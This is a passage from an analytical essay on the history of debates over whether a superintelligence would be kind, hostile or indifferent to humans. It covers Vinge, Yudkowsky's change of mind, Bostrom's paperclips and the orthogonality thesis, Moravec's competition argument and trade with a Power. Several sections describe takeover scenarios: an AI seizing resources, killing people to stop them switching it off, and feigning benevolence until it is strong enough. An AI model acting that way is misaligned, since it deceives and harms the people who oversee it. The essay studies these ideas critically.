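| No | Yes | They become Powers at once if the Powers use force. Otherwise they live in a world of their own until they outgrow it. |
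| No | No | They probably get all the computing capacity they want, or the Powers leave them alone. |

People die in only one of the four cases, but we can't infer from this how likely that case is. Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and the arguments changed from month to month, so he concluded that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers. He therefore made no forecast about whether anyone would survive, although he was the circle's most fervent optimist about what Powers would do.

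He also acknowledged that his argument could fail if morality is arbitrary, different for each observer, and a product of evolution rather than logic. In that case, he wrote, "I could be suicidally wrong", though he thought immortality and godhood might be worth the risk. He preferred to think morality is objective because the truth is usually objective and often unwelcome. That attitude is reasonable in physics, but it is weak evidence that morality has the same kind of truth.

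By the time of *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky was distinguishing goodness from kindness. He thought it "probably true" that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, but he called it "unknown" whether its ethics would look like kindness and love to humans. He also considered a "Shiva-Singularity", in which any superintelligence was certain to exterminate humankind. He thought people might still share the goal of creating a superintelligence, since dying to create something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age or in a nanotechnology war.

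That comparison explains much of his enthusiasm. He believed that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also counted the 150,000 human deaths every day as a reason not to wait. These are reasons to gamble on a Power even if its kindness is doubtful, but they give no reason to think it will be kind.

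In his symposium reply, Vinge wrote that he felt strongly drawn to Yudkowsky's eloquent case that the Singularity was both a "Good Thing" and nearly inevitable. But he distrusted the appeal, because many of the most successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not either was true. Marxists, for example, told workers that the revolution was both just and inevitable. Vinge also suspected his own motives, telling Brin that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need.

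He added that such a pair of claims is sometimes true, and that people should watch events and compare them with the scenarios they had imagined. His warning is a good reason to ask for separate evidence for each claim, though it doesn't refute Yudkowsky. An event such as a flood can be unavoidable without being good.

### Treating inferiors as one's superiors should

The maxim that Vinge remembered as Good's gives a Power a reason to be kind that doesn't depend on moral truth. In the NASA version of his essay, Vinge called it the "Meta-Golden Rule" and paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He couldn't find where Good had written it, though he clearly recalled hearing of it in the 1960s. When he asked about it online, people pointed him to Andrew Haley and G. Harry Stine, who had written about the law that might apply between humans and extraterrestrials.

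The ordinary golden rule has an obvious practical reward among equals, because a neighbour you help today may help you tomorrow. Humans can't repay a Power in this way. The Meta-Golden Rule gives a Power a different reason to be kind to lesser minds. However great it is, it may one day meet something greater, and it would want that being to follow the same rule. Vinge thought the idea wonderful and paradoxical, but he admitted that most of his friends didn't believe it, because its game-theoretic payoff is so hard to state. He suggested that if humans managed to follow the rule themselves, they might learn something about how plausible such kindness is in our universe.

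In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky described one way a Power might benefit from being benevolent, which he called the Mortal/Singularity Compact. Suppose one civilisation in a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) can check what earlier Powers did to their creators before it creates its own. If it finds that those Powers killed their creators, it presumably won't build one. Powers that want more Powers to exist therefore have a reason to treat their creators well. Since so few civilisations can check, each Power sets aside only a quintillionth of its capacity for its creators.

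A quintillionth of a Power's resources may not be enough to keep everyone alive. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, so a quintillionth of its output is about 380 megawatts, roughly the output of one medium-sized power station. Divided among eight billion people, that is about a twentieth of a watt each, while a human body needs about a hundred watts. For the gift to be enough, a Power would have to control a great many stars or run people as programs that use very little energy. Yudkowsky gave the Compact a low probability.

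The main problem with the Meta-Golden Rule is that a Power follows it only if it expects to meet a superior who knows how it has behaved and cares. Humans have kept pigs for thousands of years, and few farmers have treated them better because they worried that aliens might judge them.

### Bacteria and companies

Vinge made a different argument in "Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?", a 1996 essay for the British national science fiction convention. He thought people feared the posthuman era because they reasoned from how humans treat animals. They also saw evolution as a struggle in which one creature succeeds at another's expense and the loser dies without offspring. Vinge considered this view very narrow and offered two other models.

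One was bacteria, which compete and eat each other but also exchange genetic material across a very wide range of types, so the losers often contribute to later solutions. Vinge compared the whole kingdom to a library of 4 billion years of solutions. Doctors encounter these solutions whenever bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. Almost 2 billion years ago, free oxygen drove the bacteria that can't tolerate it from the open surface, but they survive in places that oxygen doesn't reach.

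His other model was the business corporation. Corporations compete mainly through knowledge, and when one fails, nearly all of its people survive and take what they know to other firms. Corporations can also merge, grow, shrink or split up much more freely than bacteria can.

Vinge then imagined a worldwide network of billions of reasoning nodes, many of them superhuman, whose boundaries constantly shift. Competition among them would be "more a sharing in which the losers continue to participate". A large mind might form to solve a complex problem and then break up into smaller ones, some perhaps no larger than a human mind. He admitted that this world would still be frightening, because it would undermine the idea of a lasting self, but he thought it needn't be cruel or end in "cold extinction".

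This essay makes a peaceful life among Powers easier to imagine, but it offers humans doubtful comfort, because mainly information survives in both models. When one company buys another, it may keep the patents and dismiss the staff. A Power could likewise copy everything humans know into its library and have no further use for the humans. If they lost the whole Earth, they would have nowhere else to go, whereas dismissed staff can at least look for work elsewhere.

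### Children and future selves

Some writers thought it was a mistake to ask how Powers would treat us, because the question treats them as strangers. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". Becoming our successors and creating them are different hopes, and each has a well-known advocate.

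The roboticist Hans Moravec titled his 1988 book *Mind Children* because he regarded future intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. They would inherit human culture instead of genes, and people could take pride in them as parents do. Brin touched on the same hope in his symposium commentary, where he asked whether people could design their successors to think of themselves as human. He hoped these descendants would sometimes realise that we had been pretty good "for souped-up cavemen".

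A parent can be proud of children who replace him, so this view may change how people feel about being replaced without making it less likely. Moravec himself expected the biological parents to fade away in time. Vinge mentioned a gentler scenario of his own, a soft takeoff in which old-style humans keep the Earth while "hardball competition" prevails everywhere else. Even there, the parents' safety seems to depend more on the arrangement than on their children's affection.

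The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known champion of the other hope, that humans will become Powers themselves and so needn't fear them. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that people would merge with their machines until no clear line remained between them. The best outcome Vinge could imagine in 1993 included something similar. He hoped that humans would become their own successors, and that "our knowledge of our roots" would temper whatever injustice occurred.

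Vinge also raised the best objection, asking what fellow-feeling a mind could have, once it became great enough, with the soul it originally was. People know that they were once infants, but this alone doesn't make them kind to infants. Knowing that it was once human may do even less to make a Power kind to humans if its human childhood is a billionth of its memories. The merger would also reach some people before others. One of Vinge's informal reviewers pointed out that increasing the intelligence of individual humans would create a "rather sinister elite", whose members might treat everyone else as elites often have.

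### A mind without fangs

This objection led Vinge to suggest that a machine might be safer than an enhanced human. Millions of years of evolution have led humans to treat competition as deadly, he wrote, although in the modern world losers often adopt the winners' methods and join their enterprises. An enhanced human would keep this tendency after becoming superhuman. Vinge wrote that a creature built from scratch might possibly be far more benign than one whose mind had grown out of "fang and talon".

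Hibbard later based a political programme on a similar idea in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*. He argued that people have to accept the competitive motives they evolved with but can design the motives of machines. He therefore called for a broad movement to regulate machines' motives and preserve the trend towards social equality.

Evolution gave mammals both aggression and affection for their young. A machine built from scratch would have neither unless its engineers supplied them. Without aggression, it would have one less reason to hurt people, but without affection it would be indifferent to them and might harm them if it had a use for their atoms. Today's AI models aren't built from scratch in this sense, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which contains plenty of both kindness and aggression.

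Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it would keep caring about people after it had surpassed them. He argued that people won't be able to keep AI submissive once it is much smarter than they are. He could think of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts into AI.

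Hinton's proposal is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's 1998 advice. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to keep their own wishes out of the machine, because he expected intelligence to supply the right goals. Hinton doesn't expect that, so he thinks somebody has to put the goals in and make sure they stay there. Yudkowsky soon came to this view himself, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need.

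The comparison with mothers also suggests how hard this would be. A mother's care for her baby evolved over millions of years because animals that neglected their young left fewer descendants. Species could survive those failures because other mothers took better care of their young. Engineers who got the instinct wrong in the first Power might not get a chance to correct it.

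## Why did others expect it to be hostile or indifferent?

Most writers who feared a Power didn't expect it to hate anyone. Some thought stronger competitors would take the resources humans need to live. Others reasoned from how humans treat animals, or feared a mind whose goal had nothing to do with humans. These arguments rest on different premises, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

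### Stronger competitors

In his 1993 essay, Vinge called the physical extinction of the human race "one possibility", but he didn't explain how it would happen. He only repeated Drexler's remark that nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, would be so powerful that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens.

Moravec supplied a mechanism in his book *Robot*, and it reached a much larger audience when Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted it in the magazine *Wired*. Moravec began with biology. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, he wrote, northern placental mammals took only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all the southern marsupials, because their bodies and brains worked slightly better. In a completely free market, he expected superior robots to do the same to humans:

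1. Robot industries need matter, energy and space, and so do humans.
2. The supply is limited and goes to whoever pays most.
3. Robot industries get more out of each unit, so they can outbid humans.
4. Humans who can't afford the necessities of life die.

None of these steps depends on what the robots think of humans. The robots would compete with one another and only "incidentally" drive prices beyond human reach. People who buy holiday homes can price a family out of its village in the same way, without disliking the family or knowing it exists.

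The biological evidence is weaker than Moravec made it sound. More than a hundred species of opossum still live in the Americas, and one has spread as far north as Canada. Fossils suggest that South America's large pouched predators had mostly died out before cats and dogs arrived from the north. But the economic argument doesn't need the marsupial example. It depends more on the second step, and Moravec admitted that real markets aren't completely free. Governments could tax the robots and support humans "in high style", perhaps for a long while.

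Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was most worried about self-replication, because one robot can become many, unlike a bomb, which goes off only once. If a robot and all its copies each made one new copy a day, there would be about a billion after a month. Joy's extreme example came from Drexler, who had described artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce all life on Earth to dust within days. These would have no attitude to humans because they would have no minds. So a person who knows what a competitor consumes and how fast it spreads can predict that it will displace humans, even without knowing anything about its thoughts.

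Hugo de Garis, who worked on building artificial brains, predicted in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990) that the main political question of the twenty-first century would be whether humans or "artilects" (artificial intellects) should be the dominant species. He argued that humans could never be sure how advanced artilects felt about them, because artilects would be unfathomably complex and might modify themselves by a kind of Darwinian evolution. He therefore thought nobody could rule out hostilities.

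In his 2001 essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis imagined artilects deciding "for whatever reason" that humans were so inferior, and such a pest, that they should be exterminated. He expected humanity to split over this risk into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who don't. In *The Artilect War* (2008), he still predicted that this dispute would dominate global politics later in the century.

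De Garis's argument amounts to Vinge's claim that a superintelligence would be unpredictable, with one frightening possibility singled out. It gives no reason to expect hostility rather than devotion, though it may be a good reason not to build an artilect, just as people sensibly refuse to board an aircraft that no engineer has inspected.

A Power could treat humans as pests without hating them. A farmer who poisons rats usually objects only to their eating his grain. A Power might likewise object only to what humans could do to it, such as switching it off or building a rival.

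### As humans treat animals

Vinge wrote that extinction "may not be the scariest possibility", and asked readers to think of the different ways humans relate to animals. People in one city may pamper dogs, experiment on mice, ignore pigeons and kill large numbers of chickens for food, though few of them wish any of these animals harm.

The argument from animals assumes that a Power would relate to humans roughly as humans relate to animals, and that it would put its own convenience ahead of that of humans. What happened to people would then depend mostly on whether it had a use for them. A Power could neglect people without having any attitude toward them. It would have to notice them to use them, as a farmer notices which hens are laying, but it wouldn't need to bear them malice. It would probably keep them as pets only if it liked having them around.

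Being useful to a stronger species can make animals very numerous without benefiting the individual animals, as with battery hens. In 2018 the biologists Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that livestock make up about 60% of the world's mammals by mass, humans 36% and wild mammals 4%.

Vinge expected a posthuman world to have plenty of work for minds of about human ability, such as running a device or handling the lower functions of a larger mind. Some might only process signals. Others might be very humanlike, but so dedicated to one task that we would put them in a mental hospital. None of them would need to be flesh and blood, though they might be the closest thing left to human beings. People could die out while minds rather like theirs went on working as components. Vinge found this scarier than extinction, which is easy to understand if those minds could suffer.

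This outcome depends on a guess about engineering. Farmers keep hens because they don't know how to make eggs without them. A Power that could design its own components would have little reason to make a signal processor humanlike or give it feelings. Vinge himself had moved away from the analogy by his 1996 essay.

The danger also doesn't require a machine with aims of its own. Joy quoted a passage in which a small human elite controls the machines and everyone else ends up with "the status of domestic animals", fed and kept busy with harmless hobbies. He had read it in a book by Kurzweil, and learned only when he turned the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski offered no forecast for the case where machines make all the decisions, because he thought it impossible to guess how they would behave.

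### A goal that leaves people out

In 1998 Bostrom could imagine a superintelligence whose only goal was to make park benches, but he couldn't see why anyone would build one. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) changed the example to paperclips and suggested that someone might build such a superintelligence by accident. In his example, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing its goal system and produce a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns first the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

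The example needs four premises:

1. A mind can be extremely intelligent and still have a goal unrelated to human good.
2. A superintelligence ends up with such a goal, and always wants more of whatever the goal is.
3. The matter and energy that humans need would help it.
4. Nobody can stop it.

The third premise is a case of instrumental convergence. Bostrom supported the fourth by arguing that the first superintelligence might well have no rival, because it could plan better than anyone else and invent new technology. It could then kill all other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour or stop them from interfering. The second premise is the hardest to support. Some writers defend it by counting possible goals, but Bostrom's example shows only that one serious mistake could be enough.

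None of the premises requires the superintelligence to have any feelings about people, or even to want their atoms very much. In March 1999, when the Extropians were arguing about Yudkowsky's AI, the subscriber Billy Brown wrote that he couldn't see a Power being concerned about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". Bostrom asked why not. He argued that if it was better off with people's atoms than without them, "however slightly", everyone could die, unless its makers had been wise enough to make it ethical.

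An adult's body contains about four grams of iron, enough for perhaps four paperclips. Almost any human would find it monstrous to kill someone for them, but a mind that values only paperclips would have no reason not to, except the trouble of extracting the iron.

The same reasoning shows how little kindness people would need. In December 1998 Bostrom argued on the list that humans who refused to become computer programs might be a waste of resources, but that the universe had enough to support them anyway. The Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a Power could leave that light to humans and still have nearly all of the Sun's output. This is comforting only if the Power gives human survival at least some weight, because being able to spare the light easily doesn't mean it would.

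In a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that people expect hatred or love from a machine because they imagine themselves in its place. His example was an old science-fiction magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked why an insect would find a woman attractive. To him she simply was attractive, so he assumed any creature would agree.

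Yudkowsky also cited experiments in which the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When people retold the stories or answered questions about them, they still tended to treat Uncomp as if it had human limits, such as attending to one thing at a time. They did this even more strongly with stories about God.

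By then Yudkowsky had given up the view that intelligence would supply the right goals. He thought two AI designs might differ more than a person differs from a petunia, so nobody could infer an AI's motives from its intelligence alone. In his best-known sentence on the subject, in the published chapter, he wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

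His warning about imagining oneself in the machine's place counts against de Garis's contemptuous artilects as much as against the kindly Powers of the previous decade. However, it doesn't show that an AI would be indifferent. Many kinds of mind are possible, but that doesn't determine which kind engineers will build, and a mind that learned from humans might resemble humans more than a petunia does.

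In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction because it relies on machines resenting low status as primates do. They thought the more likely danger was that an AI would harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for something other than keeping humans alive. They added that such an AI might feign benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, since people would destroy it if they knew its goal. Good behaviour from a weak AI would therefore be poor evidence that a more powerful one cared about people.

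### Somewhere else to live

In his 1998 commentary, Nielsen questioned the assumption that a superintelligence would want what humans have. He wrote that very intelligent beings don't always seek power over others, giving the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for President. Humans and bacteria each have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means, and they mostly don't compete for the same things. A superintelligence might likewise fill a niche that no human occupies.

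Vinge found the comparison plausible. He suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, the extremely dense remnant of a dead star, because data could move faster there. But he added that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be "stuck in our domains". Even if they were unimpressive by a Power's standards, they could be a serious problem for humans.

Brown gave a similar answer to Bostrom's question about atoms. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence's morals were more likely to be correct than ours, but his main argument didn't depend on its morals. A mind running 10<sup>12</sup> times faster than a human one would experience a single day as 2.7 billion years, so it would find moving matter around agonisingly slow. Brown therefore expected it to turn a few cubic metres of matter into a better computer, move in, and then leave for a custom-made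 reality or a more exotic part of the universe before changing much of the Earth.

But the nearest known neutron star is about 400 light years away, so the journey would take at least four centuries, which at Brown's speed would feel like 400 trillion years. A mind that could tolerate that wait, perhaps by switching itself off on the way, could also tolerate the few days needed to take the Earth apart. And because software can be copied, one copy could leave for the neutron star while another stayed to dismantle the Earth.

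Bacteria are also an unusually hopeful comparison. They survive among humans because they are tiny, breed in minutes and live almost everywhere, including inside us, where we depend on many of them. Humans are large, breed slowly and need a lot of land, water and breathable air. Such species have generally done worse when a more capable one arrived. By Nielsen's argument, coexistence is possible, but to predict it, a forecaster would still need some reason to think the Power had no use for the Earth.

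### Trading with a Power

Sandberg's reply allows that the two sides may want the same things. When he discussed in his symposium commentary whether technologically advanced groups would leave others far behind, he appealed to the law of comparative advantage. Under this law, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, provided their relative costs differ.

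Suppose that a Power and a woman can each make computer chips or repair solar panels:

| | Chips made in a day | Panels repaired in a day | Chips given up to repair one panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Power | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| The woman | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The Power is far better at both jobs. But it could make ten chips in the time it spends repairing a panel, while the woman could make only half a chip in the time she spends repairing one. Suppose they trade four chips for each repaired panel. She repairs two panels a day and receives eight chips, instead of the one she could have made herself. The Power gives up eight chips but saves enough time to make 20, so it gains 12. It therefore has a selfish reason to keep trading with her, even if it doesn't like her.

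However, Ricardo's law doesn't guarantee that she can live on what she earns. Suppose she rents the land that grows her food, and the Power could use the same land to produce 30 chips a day. Her landlord will want at least 30 chips. But the Power will never pay more than 20 for her two repairs, because at that price it might as well do them itself. She is still better off repairing panels than making chips, as the law predicts, but she can't pay the rent. This is Moravec's argument again, and it works even though both sides gain from every trade.

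The numbers are invented, but the gap could easily be that large. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. A solar farm of that size would produce roughly ten kilowatts on average, a hundred times the power a human body uses. A Power that could turn electricity into useful work with even modest efficiency would get more from the land than from the person it feeds.

Something similar has already happened to working horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920 and about three million by 1960. Tractors and trucks had reduced the value of the horses' work, though they were as strong as ever, until for most owners it no longer covered the cost of feeding them.

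Unlike a horse, a person may own her land. She then pays no rent and can eat whatever she grows, even if her work is worth very little. But the Power may gain more by taking the land than by trading with her. If it takes the land and she dies, it gains the 30 chips a day that the land can produce and loses the 12 it was gaining from trade, for a net gain of 18. Even if she worked for next to nothing, trading with her would always be worth less than 20 chips a day to it. It will leave her alone only if it would lose more than it gained by seizing the land, or if it cares about her or her rights.

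Ricardo could leave this possibility out because he assumed that each side kept what it owned. Sandberg had a reason to assume the same. He doubted that any one technology would give its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else, since rivals would be working on it too, and he pointed out that the United States had failed to keep nuclear weapons to itself. He thought Bostrom's case, a superintelligence without rivals, was unlikely. The reply from trade therefore depends at least as much on how power is distributed as on economics.

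Benford expected that even those who had passed through the Singularity would need protection from the "outraged humanity" they had left behind. Vinge disagreed. He thought they would soon have their own infrastructure and no special need for anyone else. If he was right, humans would have little to bargain with.

Hanson has offered a better reason for a Power to respect property. In a 2009 blog post, he argued that people should care more about whether robots obey the law than about whether they share human values. Robots would need laws to keep the peace with one another, and robbing humans might weaken those laws. Similarly, retired people keep their savings even though younger people could overpower them. This is a serious argument if there are many Powers of similar strength. But European settlers in North America enforced property law among themselves while taking land from the people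 who already lived there.

### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the indifference argument most recently in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die.

Their argument no longer depends on careless programmers, as Bostrom's did. They argue that engineers grow a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it. This process selects for behaviour, and the goals behind that behaviour may be quite different from what it suggests. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and so left humans with a taste for sweetness. Humans then invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides practically no energy, and nobody who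 knew only what evolution was selecting for would have predicted that.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want things at least as strange, and they argue that a world full of flourishing people is very unlikely to be the most efficient way to get them. They think the AI would kill people as a side effect of using the Earth for something else, or to stop them from building a rival. They consider its exact wants unpredictable but are confident that it would kill people.

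Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, published one of the more serious replies in her magazine that September. She focused on the book's claim that humanity gets only one try, because methods that work on weaker systems may fail on the first one able to kill everybody. Collier argued that this claim depends on a sudden leap in ability, which the book does little to defend. If AI improves gradually, researchers can study many systems nearly as capable as the dangerous one and learn from failures that people survive.

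Collier's objection weakens the title's claim about "everyone" more than it weakens the argument for indifference. Even if progress is gradual, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and nobody will have tested their methods on a system in that position. But engineers often build bridges larger than any before, and what they learned from smaller ones usually helps. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that such lessons almost certainly won't carry over to a superintelligence, and an analogy with sucralose can't show that.

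## Does greater intelligence bring better values?

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky expected a Power to do what is right, and he now expects a superintelligence to kill everyone. His estimate of how capable such a mind would be has hardly changed, but he no longer believes that intelligence brings good values. Most optimists and pessimists about Powers disagree about this too.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

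Yudkowsky's view changed over about five years. In a post of 7 September 1998, he recalled that he had once been sure the Powers would be ethical, and had concluded that he would survive and become a Power himself. He now found that dream "suspiciously malleable to my own desires". By then he accepted that ethical Powers might still kill everyone, but he still expected intelligence to bring ethics.

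In the same post he wrote that his dedication to the Singularity would hardly change if the probabilities of these outcomes varied between 0% and 90%. He saw this as an advantage, because it let him weigh every argument calmly. But it also meant that arguments about a Power's values could hardly affect what he did, so he had little reason to examine his premises closely. He made a similar criticism himself in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of several September 2008 posts about his early mistakes. He wrote that he hadn't been much interested in refuting his belief that life had meaning, because his reasoning always set aside the case in which it had none.

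Yudkowsky's first serious doubt came in 2000, according to his essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*. He believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was right, so nobody could have a good reason to object. Then he realized that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. His answer was that if life is meaningless, nothing is right, including respecting their wishes. But these people would still have a reason to oppose his project now and support one that would respect their wishes. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) and would probably prefer not to die whether or not life had meaning.

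Fabulich had raised much the same objection in February 1999, and Yudkowsky had answered it within hours. The doubt in 2000 had more effect because he now had to work out how to write a fallback morality for an AI to use if it found no goals by pure logic. Until then he had left morality to the machine, so he had never needed to explain how a program could contain any. Yudkowsky warned that his memory of these years was unreliable, but this account fits his statement in September 2000 that programmers could give an AI default goals.

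*Creating Friendly AI*, from June 2001, shows Yudkowsky about halfway through changing his mind. He answered the fear that AIs would serve their own goals instead of humanity's by asking, "What goals? Where would these goals come from?" A complex trait, he argued, won't appear in source code by itself any more than a pizza will grow on a palm tree. This is a good reply to people who expect a machine to become selfish spontaneously, and an equally good one to people who expect it to become kind spontaneously, as he had three years before.

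He still hoped to find an objective morality, which he described as a meaning of life that one could explain to a rock, but his design no longer depended on it. The AI would start with its programmers' moral principles and use some of them to check and correct others. A footnote for readers who knew his older views explained that he had stopped letting the possibility of an objective morality cancel out the possibility that none exists. Programmers also had a target in the meantime, since he expected at least 95% of people to agree that wiping out the human species would be bad.

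The last step came from a science fiction story that he never finished. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the plot involved something like an "Outcome Pump", a device that makes a chosen outcome happen without thinking. In a 2007 post he had imagined a man using such a device to get his mother out of a burning building. The device contains nothing that could understand the man or care about his mother, and it fulfils his request by making the gas main explode, which hurls her out of the building.

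Yudkowsky called human intelligence, natural selection and the imaginary device optimization processes, meaning that each narrows the future to a small part of what is possible. In a mind, a model of the world predicts what each action would lead to, and a "utility function" ranks the results. If someone replaced the ranking and left the model alone, the mind would pursue a different goal just as skilfully. In 2001 he hadn't known whether a superintelligence could spend its existence making paperclips, but now he thought it plainly could.

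Yudkowsky was unsure when this happened. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, it was in 2003, but a reader who had followed his work at the time remembered it happening about a year earlier. It had certainly happened by May 2004, when Yudkowsky (2004) remarked that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "superintelligence". On his website, he later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

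He later concluded that his 1997 design would definitely have wiped out humanity by turning everything in its reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. When he published this conclusion on the blog Overcoming Bias, one reader complained that he hadn't explained how it followed. It follows because the AI was meant to collect intelligence and resources until it discovered a truth that gave it a goal. If no truth can do this, the AI would go on collecting forever, and the resources it took would include the material in human bodies.

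### The premise he gave up

Yudkowsky gave up the premise that any mind that discovers what is good will try to bring it about. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he wrote that he had thought of "should" as something compelling in itself, which would bind any mind that derived it. He had assumed, without ever saying so, that an argument able to move any mind is the same thing people mean by "right".

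He found a related mistake in his proof that an AI could ignore the possibility that nothing matters. His reason for discarding the case in which every outcome has a value of zero applies equally to the case in which every outcome has a value of 100. Only differences in value can affect a choice, but he had been treating value as if it were a substance that the universe either contained or lacked.

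He still holds that some moral claims are true, and he expects a superintelligence to be very good at working out what people mean by them. But it could know exactly what humans call good, as a historian knows what the Romans thought honourable, and have no wish to act on it.

He dropped the premise because a mind is a physical system, so an argument can affect it only through some mechanism. For any argument, however good, someone could in principle build a system that takes it in and acts otherwise. This shows a gap in the 1998 argument, which did not explain how moral knowledge would lead to action. It is less clear that he has shown such minds to be easy to build. A device in an unfinished story proves nothing about real minds, although it may have been useful for no longer thinking of intelligence as a human quality.

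A reader who posted as Roko objected that some minds aren't optimization processes in this sense. Humans, for example, don't seem to maximise any fixed quantity. Yudkowsky agreed about humans, whom he regards as "hacks" put together by natural selection, but he thought the insight held anyway. He was right that it refutes the claim that every superintelligence must be good, since a single possible mind with a replaceable goal is enough to do that. But Roko's objection matters for predicting the minds that engineers will build, because those may resemble people instead.

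### Park benches

Bostrom rejected the premise at the 1998 symposium, while Yudkowsky was still defending it. Bostrom wrote that it was a mistake to think a sufficiently intelligent being will "revolt" and replace its goal with a "worthy" one. He thought this was at most a law of human psychology, and perhaps not even that, and a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. His example was a superintelligence that fills the universe with park benches.

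Such a mind would know that people invented benches to sit on, and that nobody would be left to sit on these. That knowledge would give it a reason to stop only if it wanted people to have somewhere to sit.

Bostrom also expected such a mind to keep its fundamental values, and Yudkowsky later gave the usual argument for this. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows that he would then kill people, and he doesn't want that now. The bench-maker would likewise refuse to be turned into a philanthropist, because it judges the offer by how many benches would result, and a philanthropist would build fewer.

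The argument works for a mind that has one clear final goal and can foresee what a change would do. Many people do not fit that description. A woman may study philosophy hoping it will change what she cares about, because she values being right more than any of her present opinions. A machine with the same attitude might well acquire better values as it became more intelligent, and this is roughly what Yudkowsky was trying to design in 2001. But somebody would have to give it that attitude first, since a machine like the bench-maker has no use for being right about ethics.

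Bostrom wasn't entirely consistent at the time. In the same month, when he proposed his hedge to Yudkowsky, he wrote that a superintelligence should adopt an objective morality if there is one. He may have been granting Yudkowsky's premises for the sake of argument. If he meant it, the exception could matter a great deal, because a superintelligence that would give up benches if it learned a moral truth would be far less frightening.

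### What the orthogonality thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom stated the park-bench idea carefully and named it the orthogonality thesis. It holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means something like skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means.

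The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple mind can't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind whose goal is to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long.

Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, offered an argument for the thesis in 2013. It starts with a hypothetical machine that has no aims of its own but gives superb answers to questions about how to achieve things. Someone could ask it how to produce the most park benches and connect its answers to a set of robots. The combined system would then pursue that goal with all the machine's skill. To deny the thesis, one would have to say that no such machine is possible, or that it would somehow become stupid when asked about an evil or pointless goal. Neither claim is attractive. A philosopher might object that the combined system isn't an agent, but it would be about as dangerous to people either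 way.

Human history offers weaker support. Gustave Gilbert, an American army psychologist, gave intelligence tests to the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg. Their average IQ was about 128, higher than that of roughly 97% of people. By contrast, the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos found that groups of more intelligent students cooperated more when they played the same game together many times. These players were equals who would meet again, so they could gain by cooperating. Both findings are consistent with the idea that intelligence helps people get what they want, and that what they want varies. But all of these people had human brains and human upbringings, so the findings are weak evidence about minds that have neither.

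The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely to be built. An optimist can accept it and still expect a kind Power, because she thinks engineers will aim for kindness and succeed. A pessimist needs the further premise that they will fail. In Bostrom's paperclip example, the designer makes a mistake, but showing how likely such mistakes are requires separate evidence.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky defends a stronger form of the thesis, under which building an intelligent agent with one goal is no harder than building one with another, apart from any difficulty in the goal itself. If he is right, intelligence itself does not favour kindness. The methods engineers use might still favour it or work against it, but finding out which requires studying those methods, not just reasoning about possible minds.

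### Whether reason can bind a mind

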